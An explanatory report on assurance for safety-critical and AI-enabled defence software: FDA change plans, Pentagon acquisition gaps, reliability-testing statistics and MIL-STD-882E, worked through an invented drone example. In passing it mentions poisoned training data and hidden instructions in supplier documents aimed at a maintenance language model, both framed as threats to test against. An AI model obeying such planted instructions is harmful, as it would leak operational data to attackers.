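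A weak protocol can still let bad versions through. Suppose a version that is below standard has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the company trains ten such versions and tests each one, at least one has about a 40% chance of passing. Reusing the same test images makes this worse, because developers gradually learn which changes raise the score on those images. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new images.

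These plans work because the manufacturer controls the changes and can describe them beforehand. A product built on another company's language model would be harder to cover, since the supplier could change the model before the manufacturer had run the protocol. The manufacturer would need a fixed version, or at least the right to delay each update until it had finished testing.

The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, then published a draft in 2023 and a final text in December 2024. A further edition followed on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. A defence programme could borrow the three-part structure and have the official who grants authorization approve the plan.

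### Gaps in the Pentagon's acquisition rules

Most Pentagon software programmes are supposed to use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules designed for frequent releases. The National Academies call its introduction a significant step towards software that responds to users' needs and delivers better assurance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines whether the pathway and related guidance contain instructions for programme staff on handling AI.

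They invented two programmes and took both through the pathway's planning phase. One was for AI software that would combine camera, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It would run on computers near the front line that had poor connections. The other was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Any gap that affected only the targeting programme was probably due to AI rather than to vague rules in general.

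Lugo and Davis judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for each of five concerns. They found explicit support only for testing, and even there the AI-specific advice was in supplementary documents that a programme office might overlook. Support was partial for the other four: data, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner.

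The lifecycle gaps matter most for keeping a level valid. A government-wide memo supports continued monitoring, rollback and performance standards for new versions. But Lugo and Davis found no standard way to detect drift and no clear triggers for retraining or renewed authorization. They warn that staff may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the necessary checks.

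The rules also do not clearly require traceability, meaning a record that links each release to its data, training settings, model weights and final configuration. Without this record, if the targeting system picked a wrong target, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned data or a compromised model. They might also be unable to restore the last good version. If the programme had not obtained properly documented training data from its contractor, it might be unable to retrain the model.

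Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway. Each programme's support plan would have to define triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorization. This seems a modest and useful change, because every programme would have to decide on these triggers before fielding, while people who know the mission would set the exact thresholds.

The study is a structured expert judgement about documents and does not measure how real programmes perform. One person assigned all the ratings, both programmes were fictional, and the analysis stopped before development began. The study's list of principal documents dates from November 2025 and omits the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The list also predates Instruction 8430.01, which requires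 records of models and continuous monitoring of benchmarks. Those requirements narrow the gaps, but the instruction's section on AI still has no trigger for retraining or renewed authorization.

### When learning in use comes too late

Critics of early fielding reply that some harms are too serious to learn from. If people use a system *n* times a day, a fault appears in a fraction *q* of uses, and the developer takes *t* days to notice and fix it, the expected number of failures before the fix is

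*n* × *q* × *t*.

If a system is used 10,000 times a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses and takes five days to fix will cause about five failures. In an assistant that drafts letters, these might be five wrong dates, but in a weapon that selects its own targets, they could be five strikes on the wrong people, and an update would not undo the deaths.

Rarer faults are harder to learn about. At 10,000 uses a day, a fault that occurs once in ten million uses takes about 1,000 days to appear on average. If the supplier releases a new model every three months and operators always switch to it, they will have replaced the model about ten times by then. Each version could have its own rare faults, and most versions would be replaced before anyone saw those faults. The National Academies warn that a neural network in a self-driving car may misbehave on an input it has never seen and cause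 a collision or another catastrophe.

This reply is persuasive where one failure can kill people or start a war, as in nuclear early warning, flight control and weapons release. The benefit of fielding the system six months earlier would have to be enormous to justify that risk, and feedback within days would come too late to reduce the harm from the first failure. These missions need strong evidence before fielding and again after every change that casts doubt on the earlier evidence.

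Fielding quickly makes sense for missions where people can spot errors and correct them easily, such as drafting documents, searching maintenance records and suggesting which satellite images an analyst should look at first. For these missions, a 30-day target for new models is reasonable if the system handles data securely and a poor release is easy to reverse. Early release also makes sense for security fixes to systems already in use, if the fixes pass their tests.

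Hegseth's memo emphasizes speed equally for both groups. One of its leading projects is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to an attack. An agent that compares supply routes can improve through use because planners have time to reject a bad suggestion, but an operator may have only seconds to reject one from an agent that helps choose targets.

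A programme can sometimes field updates quickly and keep strong assurance by changing the model often but leaving the run-time monitor and backup fixed. Hegseth's demand for modular designs, in which teams can replace one component without rebuilding the rest, would help. Target recognition has no simple run-time check of this kind, so each new model would need fresh evidence before anyone relied on it.

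War can justify fielding a system with less evidence, depending on how badly it could fail. A base under nightly drone attack loses people during every month of delay, so its commander could reasonably accept a new jammer with little evidence behind it if the worst likely failure is a lost radio link. The same commander would need much better evidence for an automatic gun near a civilian air route, because it could mistake an airliner for a drone and fire on it.

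## Whether tests and track records can justify a high level

The commander of that base might ask how many trials the automatic gun must complete without mistaking an airliner for a drone. Developers who trust test results can answer with a number, which is quite small for modest claims but too large for anyone to finish the tests for the most critical ones. The main positions disagree most about whether testing alone can justify a high level, because a developer who could reach one that way would have little need for proofs, audits or run-time monitors.

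### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a run so long that a system with a worse failure rate would be unlikely to achieve it. To claim a failure probability of at most *p* with confidence *C*, they need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials,

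*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. For a system that runs continuously, the failure-free time at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the hourly failure rate. The table applies both formulas to the highest failure rates that each industrial safety integrity level (SIL) allows:

| Level | Failures per use | Failure-free trials | Failures per hour | Failure-free time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
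| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

A team could test an emergency shutdown function 2,995 times, but it would also need to use the development techniques that IEC 61508 recommends. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

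Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, and showing by testing that software meets it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the limit is not excessive, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also show that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

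Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

Fixing the faults that tests find doesn't solve the problem, because tests tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In other data they cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs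 and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take at least 45,000 years.

### Faster tests and bigger fleets

Some systems can process inputs much faster in testing than they would receive them in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second in use, so testing at that speed saves no time.

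Somebody has to collect tens of thousands of independent test cases and label them correctly, even though a neural network can process the images quickly. Simulators can generate more cases, and by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving, compared with about 20 million on public roads. But a simulator may leave out a situation that the car handles badly.

A large fleet can build up a long enough record to support a serious safety claim, contrary to what the aviation figures might suggest. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a widely cited RAND study, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe. If 10,000 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover that distance in about seven months.

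However, a good car could easily fail this test. A car twice as safe as a human driver has only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The public may also expect cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take the same fleet 55 years, and passengers would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

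### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the trials are independent and come from real use, the system stays unchanged, and somebody notices every failure. Learned components put all four assumptions in doubt.

Independence fails when one cause affects many trials. A camera system blinded by low sun may get every image wrong until the car turns a corner. If images succeed or fail in groups of 100, then 30,000 images count as only about 300 independent trials, which supports a failure probability of 1% instead of 0.01%. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when an assessor suspects such grouping, a perfect run can give less confidence than a run with a few failures. This is presumably because strongly linked trials would also often produce a perfect run.

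The trials must also match real use in the kinds of situation and their frequency. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody can reliably predict its performance at one site from tests at another. The same problem arises when a neural network trained in one city is used in another. The assumption that trials match real use fails completely when an attacker chooses the inputs.

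Each update restarts the count of trials unless the developer can justify carrying over the old evidence. A system that handles 100 cases a day needs 300 days to complete 29,956 trials. If the supplier replaces its model every three months, each version completes about 9,000 trials, enough to support a claim that the failure probability is about one in 3,000. A new attack method can also make the old record obsolete.

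The last assumption, that users notice every failure, may be the weakest for language models, because their wrong answers can look right. If users notice only one failure in ten, 2,995 trials without a reported failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. Data theft can also go unnoticed, because the attacker will try to make the system appear to work normally.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a record can mislead even when it includes every failure. They consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. A cruder log would give only the total of four failures, although four missed hazards would be much worse than four false alarms.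 They find that assessors who try to handle the missing detail cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Engineers may have to guess even when they have a detailed log. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, they must work out what the car would have done without the braking to tell whether it was necessary.

### Starting with a justified belief

Testers usually know something about a system before testing it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without assuming more than they can justify. They state one belief, such as "we are 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses". Many probability distributions over the failure rate fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after the tests.

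Let θ be the confidence beforehand that the failure probability is at most a strict target ε, and let *p* be the looser limit that the testers want to claim. After *n* failure-free trials, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

This is the worst case because a good system is only just good enough to meet the target, while a bad one is only just too bad for the limit and therefore hard to catch. For ε = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.001, reaching 95% takes:

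| Confidence in the target before testing | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The simple formula requires 2,995 trials. Its "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the system being tested meets the limit.

If confidence starts at 90%, the method saves more than two thirds of the trials. The 830 trials still needed raise confidence by only five percentage points, and the rest comes from the earlier belief. No number of successes can support a claim stricter than the original target.

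*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the self-driving cars in the RAND calculation. If assessors are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. If they are only 10% confident, it rises to 476 million. To show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, less than half the human rate, assessors who start with 90% confidence would need about 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one.

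Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence before testing could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional means. That is a good reason to trust a car with a strong run-time monitor, but it gives little support for trusting a neural network that works alone. Salako and Zhao warn that when trials may not be independent, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long run of successes.

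Bloomfield and Rushby combine the method with gradual deployment. If assessors are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* failure-free hours can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. A small first fleet might need assurance for 100,000 hours, which would take 10,000 hours of testing. A first year of failure-free operation would then support a prediction for the next. Early users accept more risk than later ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if even the initial risk is acceptable.

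### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same mathematics can show how much an old record counts after an update. Suppose version A of a car has completed the 69 million miles it needed. If assessors are certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs 19 million miles if the assessors are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure is higher than A's 69 million because the assessors had a strong belief about A itself but have a weaker one about how B compares with it.

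*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the car stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, far fewer than a developer might hope, given that the software is identical and conditions have probably improved.

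These worked examples use assumed beliefs and don't assess real cars, but they show that a developer who adds up miles from many software versions is probably claiming too much.

### Whether software built to a higher level fails less

A good record for a standard could supply the missing belief. Suppose eight earlier products followed the same method and all met their targets. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product a probability of success of

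(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%.

But somebody has to show that those eight products succeeded. For a target of one failure in 10,000 uses, that requires nearly 30,000 failure-free trials of each product. The products must also be similar enough to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

Few studies compare levels directly. The best-known comparison, published by Andy German in 2003, covers level A and level B subsystems on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. It draws on static analysis by the British defence company QinetiQ, which looked for anomalies in the code. Critics of the aviation standard cite the work as evidence that the expensive extra testing at level A brought no clear benefit.

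Dewi Daniels, who had worked on the analysis for Lloyd's Register, called QinetiQ's conclusions flawed in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a mailing-list discussion. He wrote that his team had analysed the code before anyone tested it because of time pressure. Roderick Chapman asked whether that was true of all the code or only of the parts Daniels had seen. The answer matters because levels A and B differ mainly in their testing and independent checks, so an analysis done before testing would miss much of what level A is supposed to add.

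Other differences could also distort the comparison. A company may give its level A software to its best engineers, which would make the level look more effective than it is. Level A functions may also be harder to write, which would have the opposite effect. A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the level from those of the team, task, programming language and supplier.

Anomalies are also a poor measure of failures. Adelard quotes John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who wrote in 2006 that about one fault per thousand lines is considered world class for safety-critical software and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. A world-class program of 100,000 lines would therefore contain about 100 faults. It might still run for decades without failing if each fault needs a very rare combination of events to trigger it. Two programs with the same number of faults can have very different failure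 rates, so fault counts alone can neither prove nor disprove that a higher level is safer.

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a "large inductive gap" between showing that developers followed a demanding process and showing that their software is good enough. It proposes filling that gap with an explicit argument about the product itself. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) was harsher, concluding that developers of dependable systems do far more reviews and tests but use the same underlying methods as everyone else, and that these methods cannot dependably deliver today's complex applications.

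The civil aviation record is much more encouraging. By about 2014, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a railway conference paper, cites an analysis of US aviation databases in which Shooman found evidence of fewer than one failure in ten million hours for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. That is an excellent record, but this upper limit is still a hundred times higher than one failure in a billion hours. The paper also says such studies are hard to find.

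The two later crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX complicate this record. Bloomfield and Rushby list the failure of its flight-control software, MCAS, among those that often come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as required. The aviation standard is mainly a check that code meets its requirements, so even perfect compliance at level A would not correct a dangerous requirement.

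The record also can't show how much the standard contributed to safety. Aircraft have backup systems and trained pilots, and authorities investigate incidents and order corrections. There is no comparison group, because no airline flies with level D software in its flight controls. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, adds that aircraft and air traffic systems increasingly interact, which may make past success a weaker guide.

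The evidence therefore supports the whole aviation system much better than any single step between levels. Abandoning the levels because the C-130J comparison was inconclusive would be reckless. But aviation's record comes from conventional software, so it isn't evidence for a neural network, even one with similar paperwork.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about one failure in a thousand would count as weak assurance, one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong. They link weak and modest assurance to aviation levels C and D and to SILs 1 to 3, but stress that such figures are speculative. For a learned component without an independent monitor, the evidence probably reaches about this far:

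| Evidence | What it could support | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free tests on fresh, realistic cases | SIL 1 or 2 for a function that acts on demand, and SIL 3 if cases are cheap to collect and label | Linked cases and unnoticed failures |
| The record of a large fleet | About one obvious failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2 | Updates and changes in use |
| Tests plus a justified belief | Perhaps ten times better than tests alone | Finding a reason for the belief |
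| Compliance with a development standard | No failure rate by itself | No long record for learned components |

None of this evidence is enough for aviation level A, and none supports a claim about a capable attacker. Developers can rightly rely on testing for many modest functions, especially those with fast, automatic checks, but not for failures that must almost never happen.

### Data that would settle the dispute

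Better data could settle much of this question. Rushby (2014) argues that nobody can judge assurance standards by counting faults or failures in finished products, because critical software should show hardly any. He proposes testing the theory behind the standards instead. Assessors would state how confident they are that a program has no faults, predict how long it should run without failing, and compare the prediction with what happens.

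A direct experiment could give one specification to 20 teams and randomly assign half of them to a higher level, so that the best engineers don't all end up on one side. Researchers would run every program on the same million recorded cases and count failures instead of anomalies. A program that fails once in 10,000 cases should fail about 100 times, and one that fails a tenth as often should fail about 10 times, so a difference of that size would be easy to see. The experiment would be expensive and would still test only one kind of software.

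For learned components, regulators could start by requiring operators to record each version, its hours of use, its operating conditions and every known failure. Regulators should also have independent experts examine a random sample of the cases counted as successes. If the experts examine 2,995 cases and all are correct, the regulator can be 95% confident that at most one in a thousand of the supposed successes is a hidden failure.

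## Choosing levels for a mission, with a worked example

A programme manager who has to choose a level this year can't wait for regulators to collect that data, but two American procedures use information the manager already has. The US military's safety standard sets the rigour for each piece of software according to the harm the software could cause and how much control it has. NASA decides how much risk to accept for a whole mission according to the mission's importance, lifetime, complexity and cost.

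An invented resupply drone shows how both procedures work. It has three pieces of software to grade:

- The **landing-site detector** is a neural network that picks a clear patch of ground from camera images.
- The **flight controller** is conventional code that stabilises and steers the drone.
- The **maintenance assistant** is a language model on the ground that reads flight logs and manuals, then suggests repairs to mechanics.

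In the season mission, 40 drones supply army outposts in an empty desert for 90 days, after which the army scraps the drones. Soldiers stay 200 metres from the landing area until the rotors stop, and the nearest village is beyond the range of a fully charged drone. In the town mission, 200 drones supply bases and clinics for ten years, flying over towns and landing in yards that people use. All figures for the drone are illustrative.

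### How the military standard sets rigour

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, sorts accidents into four categories of severity, based on injury, financial loss and environmental damage. A catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible.

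Safety engineers normally combine severity with probability. The standard uses a different method for software, because past data cannot show how likely a particular software function is to fail. Engineers instead combine severity with one of five control categories, which gives a software criticality index. Index 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
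|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safety mechanism has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: something else must complete the command, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs a person's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
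| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the minimum work:

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety tests | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety tests | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety tests | Medium |
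| 4 | None | Safety tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

A programme can leave some of this work undone, but its manager must decide in writing whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. The users' representative must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. Requiring a written decision is useful because a manager who saves money on analysis has to put the resulting risk on record.

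The 2012 text has no guidance on machine learning, and its replacement is late. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that edition 882F would follow if officials approved a revision. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024) listed AI among the planned contents of 882F. But GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), gives a minor amendment of September 2023 as the latest edition, and a supplement the Department of the Air Force issued in May 2026 still refers to 882E.

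Mutuel's office, which certifies the safety of Army aviation systems, has begun adapting its software rules to AI, including the criteria for severity and control. The Department of the Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises aircraft programmes on adapting their certification requirements. Because rules vary by service, a drone programme should ask its own service which ones apply and specify the edition in the contract.

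### Grading the drone

Engineers start by listing hazards. Some accidents happen although every part works as designed, so Mutuel suggests supplementing the usual analysis with system-theoretic process analysis. This method looks for four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command to descend, they might be:

1. The drone does not descend when its battery is nearly empty, and it falls.
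2. It descends into a yard where a child is playing.
3. It descends too early, before another drone has left the yard.
4. It stops descending too soon and cuts its motors three metres above the ground.

Engineers then take the worst credible result for each piece of software and judge how much control the software has:

| Software | Season mission | Town mission |
|---|---|---|
| Landing-site detector | The drone hits a rock, which destroys $80,000 of equipment and cargo: negligible, category 1, **index 4** | The drone lands on someone: catastrophic, category 1, **index 1** |
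| Flight controller | The drone crashes in the desert, with the same loss: negligible, category 1, **index 4** | The drone falls on someone: catastrophic, category 1, **index 1** |
| Maintenance assistant | A worn part stays in use and the drone crashes: negligible, category 4, **index 4** | A cracked rotor stays in use and the drone falls on someone: catastrophic, category 4, **index 3** |

The season ratings depend on the desert being empty. If a drone could reach the village, its flight controller would need index 1 in that mission too. Carrying a $150,000 radio would also change the ratings, because it would make the severity of a crash marginal and move the detector and flight controller to index 3.

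The assistant is in category 4 only because mechanics inspect every rotor on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the assistant suggests. If a manager cancelled those inspections and relied on the assistant to find cracks, the assistant's index could become 2 or even 1 without any change to the software.

For the season mission, the programme needs only safety tests. It might test the detector on several hundred landings among sand, rock and scrub, and test how the flight controller performs in wind and with a failing battery. It should also measure how far a drone can fly on a full charge, because the low ratings depend on that distance.

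The town mission needs much more. Engineers must analyse the flight controller from its requirements down to its code and test it in depth. They would check that the assistant has no way to mark a drone as fit to fly, then test it on logs from drones with known faults. A good score on a general benchmark would not be enough. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a general-purpose model's general risks may be well understood when its risks in a particular mission are not.

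The detector is the hardest part to assure, because index 1 requires code analysis, which reveals little about a neural network's behaviour. The programme could pay for the analysis anyway, record a High risk or redesign the system.

### What a monitor changes

The standard ranks possible measures by how effective they usually are. For the town drone, the list might look like this:

1. **Eliminate the hazard.** The drone could lower its cargo on a cable, or land only inside fences.
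2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** Engineers could make the drone lighter and put guards around its rotors.
3. **Add a safety device.** A monitor could stop the landing if anything is in the way.
4. **Add a warning.** Lights and a siren could tell people to move.
5. **Rely on signs, training and procedures.** Programmes should avoid using these alone against catastrophic or critical hazards.

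Suppose the clinics have no room for fences and a cable would swing dangerously in the wind. The engineers add a radar monitor, which checks whether anything within five metres of the landing point moves or stands more than 15 centimetres high. The monitor doesn't have to recognise a child, so it can use conventional code. The monitor will reject some safe yards because of a bucket or a football.

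One monitor moves the detector from category 1 to category 2. That would help with a critical hazard, whose index would change from 1 to 2, but a catastrophic hazard stays at index 1. To reach category 3, the engineers add a heat sensor with separate software and let the flight controller complete a landing only if both monitors agree:

| Design | Detector's index | Each monitor's index |
|---|---|---|
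| No monitor | 1 | |
| Radar monitor | 1 | 1 |
| Radar and heat monitors, with a landing only if both agree | 2 | 1 |

With the last design, the detector no longer requires code analysis. Engineers still have to analyse the detector's own design, and they should agree with the assessor in advance on what that means for a neural network. A reasonable analysis would cover the training data, the network's structure and the training process.

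Most of the work has moved to the monitors. The standard treats software that guards against a catastrophic hazard as safety-critical. Each monitor backs up the other, so a cautious assessor might put both in category 2, which still gives index 1. However, each monitor might need only a few thousand lines of conventional code, so the work is at least feasible.

The assessor should also look for causes that could disable both monitors at once, such as heavy rain that affects radar and heat sensors. The flight controller should treat a missing reading as a reason not to land, and the drone needs enough battery to fly somewhere else.

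### How much the mission matters

The index for the season mission mainly reflects the damage that a crash would do, and hardly reflects how badly the outpost needs its supplies. NASA (2024) takes importance into account in *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads*, which puts robotic space missions into four classes. Class A accepts the least risk and Class D the most. The rules exclude aircraft, so a drone programme could borrow the method only by analogy:

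| Factor | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D | Season mission | Town mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Very high | High | Medium | Low | D | B |
| Planned lifetime | Over 5 years | 3–5 years | 1–3 years | Under 1 year | D | A |
| Complexity | Very high | High | Medium | Medium to low | D | B |
| Cost over the whole life | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to low | D | B |

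The season mission belongs in Class D, and the town mission probably in Class B. NASA tells managers to weigh the factors together, so a ten-year mission could be in Class C and a two-month mission in Class A. If the desert drones carried blood for wounded soldiers instead of spare batteries, their priority could justify Class B or A even though they fly for only 90 days.

The class mainly affects how hard engineers work to make the mission succeed. In Class D, they design for fault tolerance where a failure could injure people or cause collateral damage. In Class B, they also do so where a failure could make the mission fail. The Class D drone would therefore not need a spare motor if a motor failure only dropped batteries in the sand, but the Class B drone might need one to reach its clinic. Range safety, which protects people and property during a flight, is the same in all four classes.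 NASA also has a "Do No Harm" category for payloads that have no required lifetime, as long as they don't damage the spacecraft carrying them.

A system in a low class can be as safe as one in a high class. *A New Approach to Mission Classification and Risk Management* argues that the risk is the same across NASA's classes and only the means of reducing it differ. A project with a fixed budget can accept poorer performance or a shorter life. The season programme could likewise carry lighter loads or not fly in high winds, which is often cheaper than adding assurance.

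### Grading the attacker separately

Of the software in the season mission that still needs testing, the maintenance assistant has the lowest safety rating, but it may need the strongest security. Its flight logs contain the position of every outpost, and an enemy intelligence service could use them to plan an ambush. That danger doesn't affect the safety index, because the standard defines an accident as an event that causes unintentional harm.

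Under the Pentagon's security rules, the impact of losing confidentiality would probably be high, and the threat of a state attacker would justify OWASP's Level 3. The army could put the assistant on an isolated network and test it against hidden instructions in supplier documents. It could also replace the coordinates with code numbers before the assistant receives the logs. This last measure takes little work and is probably the most valuable, because a thief would learn much less.

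In the town mission, the system that sends out software updates probably needs the strongest protection, because one forged update could give an attacker control of all 200 drones. Vandals could also exploit the monitors by jamming the radar, which would stop every landing at a clinic. The drone would not hurt anyone, but the clinic would not get its medicine, so the programme needs another way to deliver it.

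### What the measures are worth

A programme can compare the loss that a set of measures would prevent with everything the measures cost. Let *L*₀ be the expected loss over the service life without them and *L*₁ the loss with them. If the measures cost *C* at first, *M* a year for *T* years, and *U* for each of *n* updates, they are worth buying when

*L*₀ − *L*₁ > *C* + *MT* + *Un*.

Suppose the town drones make 3 million landings in ten years and, without monitors, would cause one serious accident per million landings at a cost of $15 million each. The season drones make 3,600 landings and lose one $80,000 drone and its cargo in every 200. The two monitors prevent 90% of these losses in both missions:

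| Illustrative figures | Season mission | Town mission |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without monitors | $1.4 million | $45 million |
| **Loss that the monitors prevent** | **$1.3 million** | **$40.5 million** |
| Developing and assuring the monitors | $6 million | $6 million |
| Sensors, at $10,000 per drone | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Maintenance, at $200,000 a year | None | $2 million |
| Re-assurance, at $150,000 per update | None | $6 million for 40 updates |
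| **Total cost** | **$6.4 million** | **$16 million** |

The monitors are worth their cost over towns but not for the season mission in the desert. The town monitors would still pay for themselves if the true accident rate were less than half the assumed rate, and the season monitors would not even if crashes were four times as common. For the season mission, spending $200,000 on extra training images and field tests would be a better investment if it prevented a third of the crashes, which would save about $480,000.

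If the town programme has already developed the monitors, however, the season programme might need to spend only $400,000 on sensors and $200,000 on desert tests to prevent $1.3 million of losses. A measure too expensive for one short mission can be worth its cost when several missions share it.

Updates also change the calculation. With the monitors in place, the remaining accidents in the town mission cost an expected $450,000 a year. Re-assuring the software after four updates a year costs $600,000, which is more than the updates could save by preventing landing accidents, even if they prevented all of them. Limiting routine updates to one a year would cut the cost of re-assurance over ten years from $6 million to $1.5 million, not counting urgent security fixes. Robbins and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which changes require a team to repeat the assurance process. For this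 drone, those changes might include a retrained detector or a different camera.

The calculation alone should not determine how many deaths are acceptable. Even with both monitors, the town fleet has about a 26% chance of at least one serious landing accident in ten years. If an assessor judged such an accident "remote", the standard's matrix would rate the risk as Serious. Even though the monitors passed the financial test, an official could reasonably refuse to accept that risk and move deliveries to places with room for fences.

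Real programmes also need actual prices, because general figures are a weak guide to the cost of one more level. In 2024 Cox repeated estimates of 20 to 30 times the cost of traditional software, but these compare two broad kinds of software, not neighbouring levels. The number of objectives in DO-178C rises most between levels D and C, but one objective can take far more work than another. Common Criteria gives only a rough idea of which levels are affordable and includes no prices.

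A buyer can get better cost figures by asking suppliers to price each part at two neighbouring levels. The quotes should separate the cost of the first approval from the cost of each update, because a supplier with a low initial price may charge a lot for re-assurance.

### Why levels do not convert

A supplier may offer a flight controller with level B evidence from civil aviation and claim that this equals index 1 or 2. No table could reliably convert between the two, because each label leaves out information needed to assign the other.

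Two functions can both have index 1 with failures of different severity, because the standard combines severity with control. For example, one function could permanently injure a mechanic's hand, and nothing else can intervene. The other could make the drone fall on a crowd, but an independent monitor has time to act. Aviation levels start from the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, so the two functions could easily get different levels. A rule based only on the index would have to give them the same level.

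The other scales are no easier to convert. For software, MIL-STD-882E deliberately avoids the failure rates that define safety integrity levels. If the maintenance assistant had a high Common Criteria level, a buyer still could not tell from it how much harm the assistant's advice could do.

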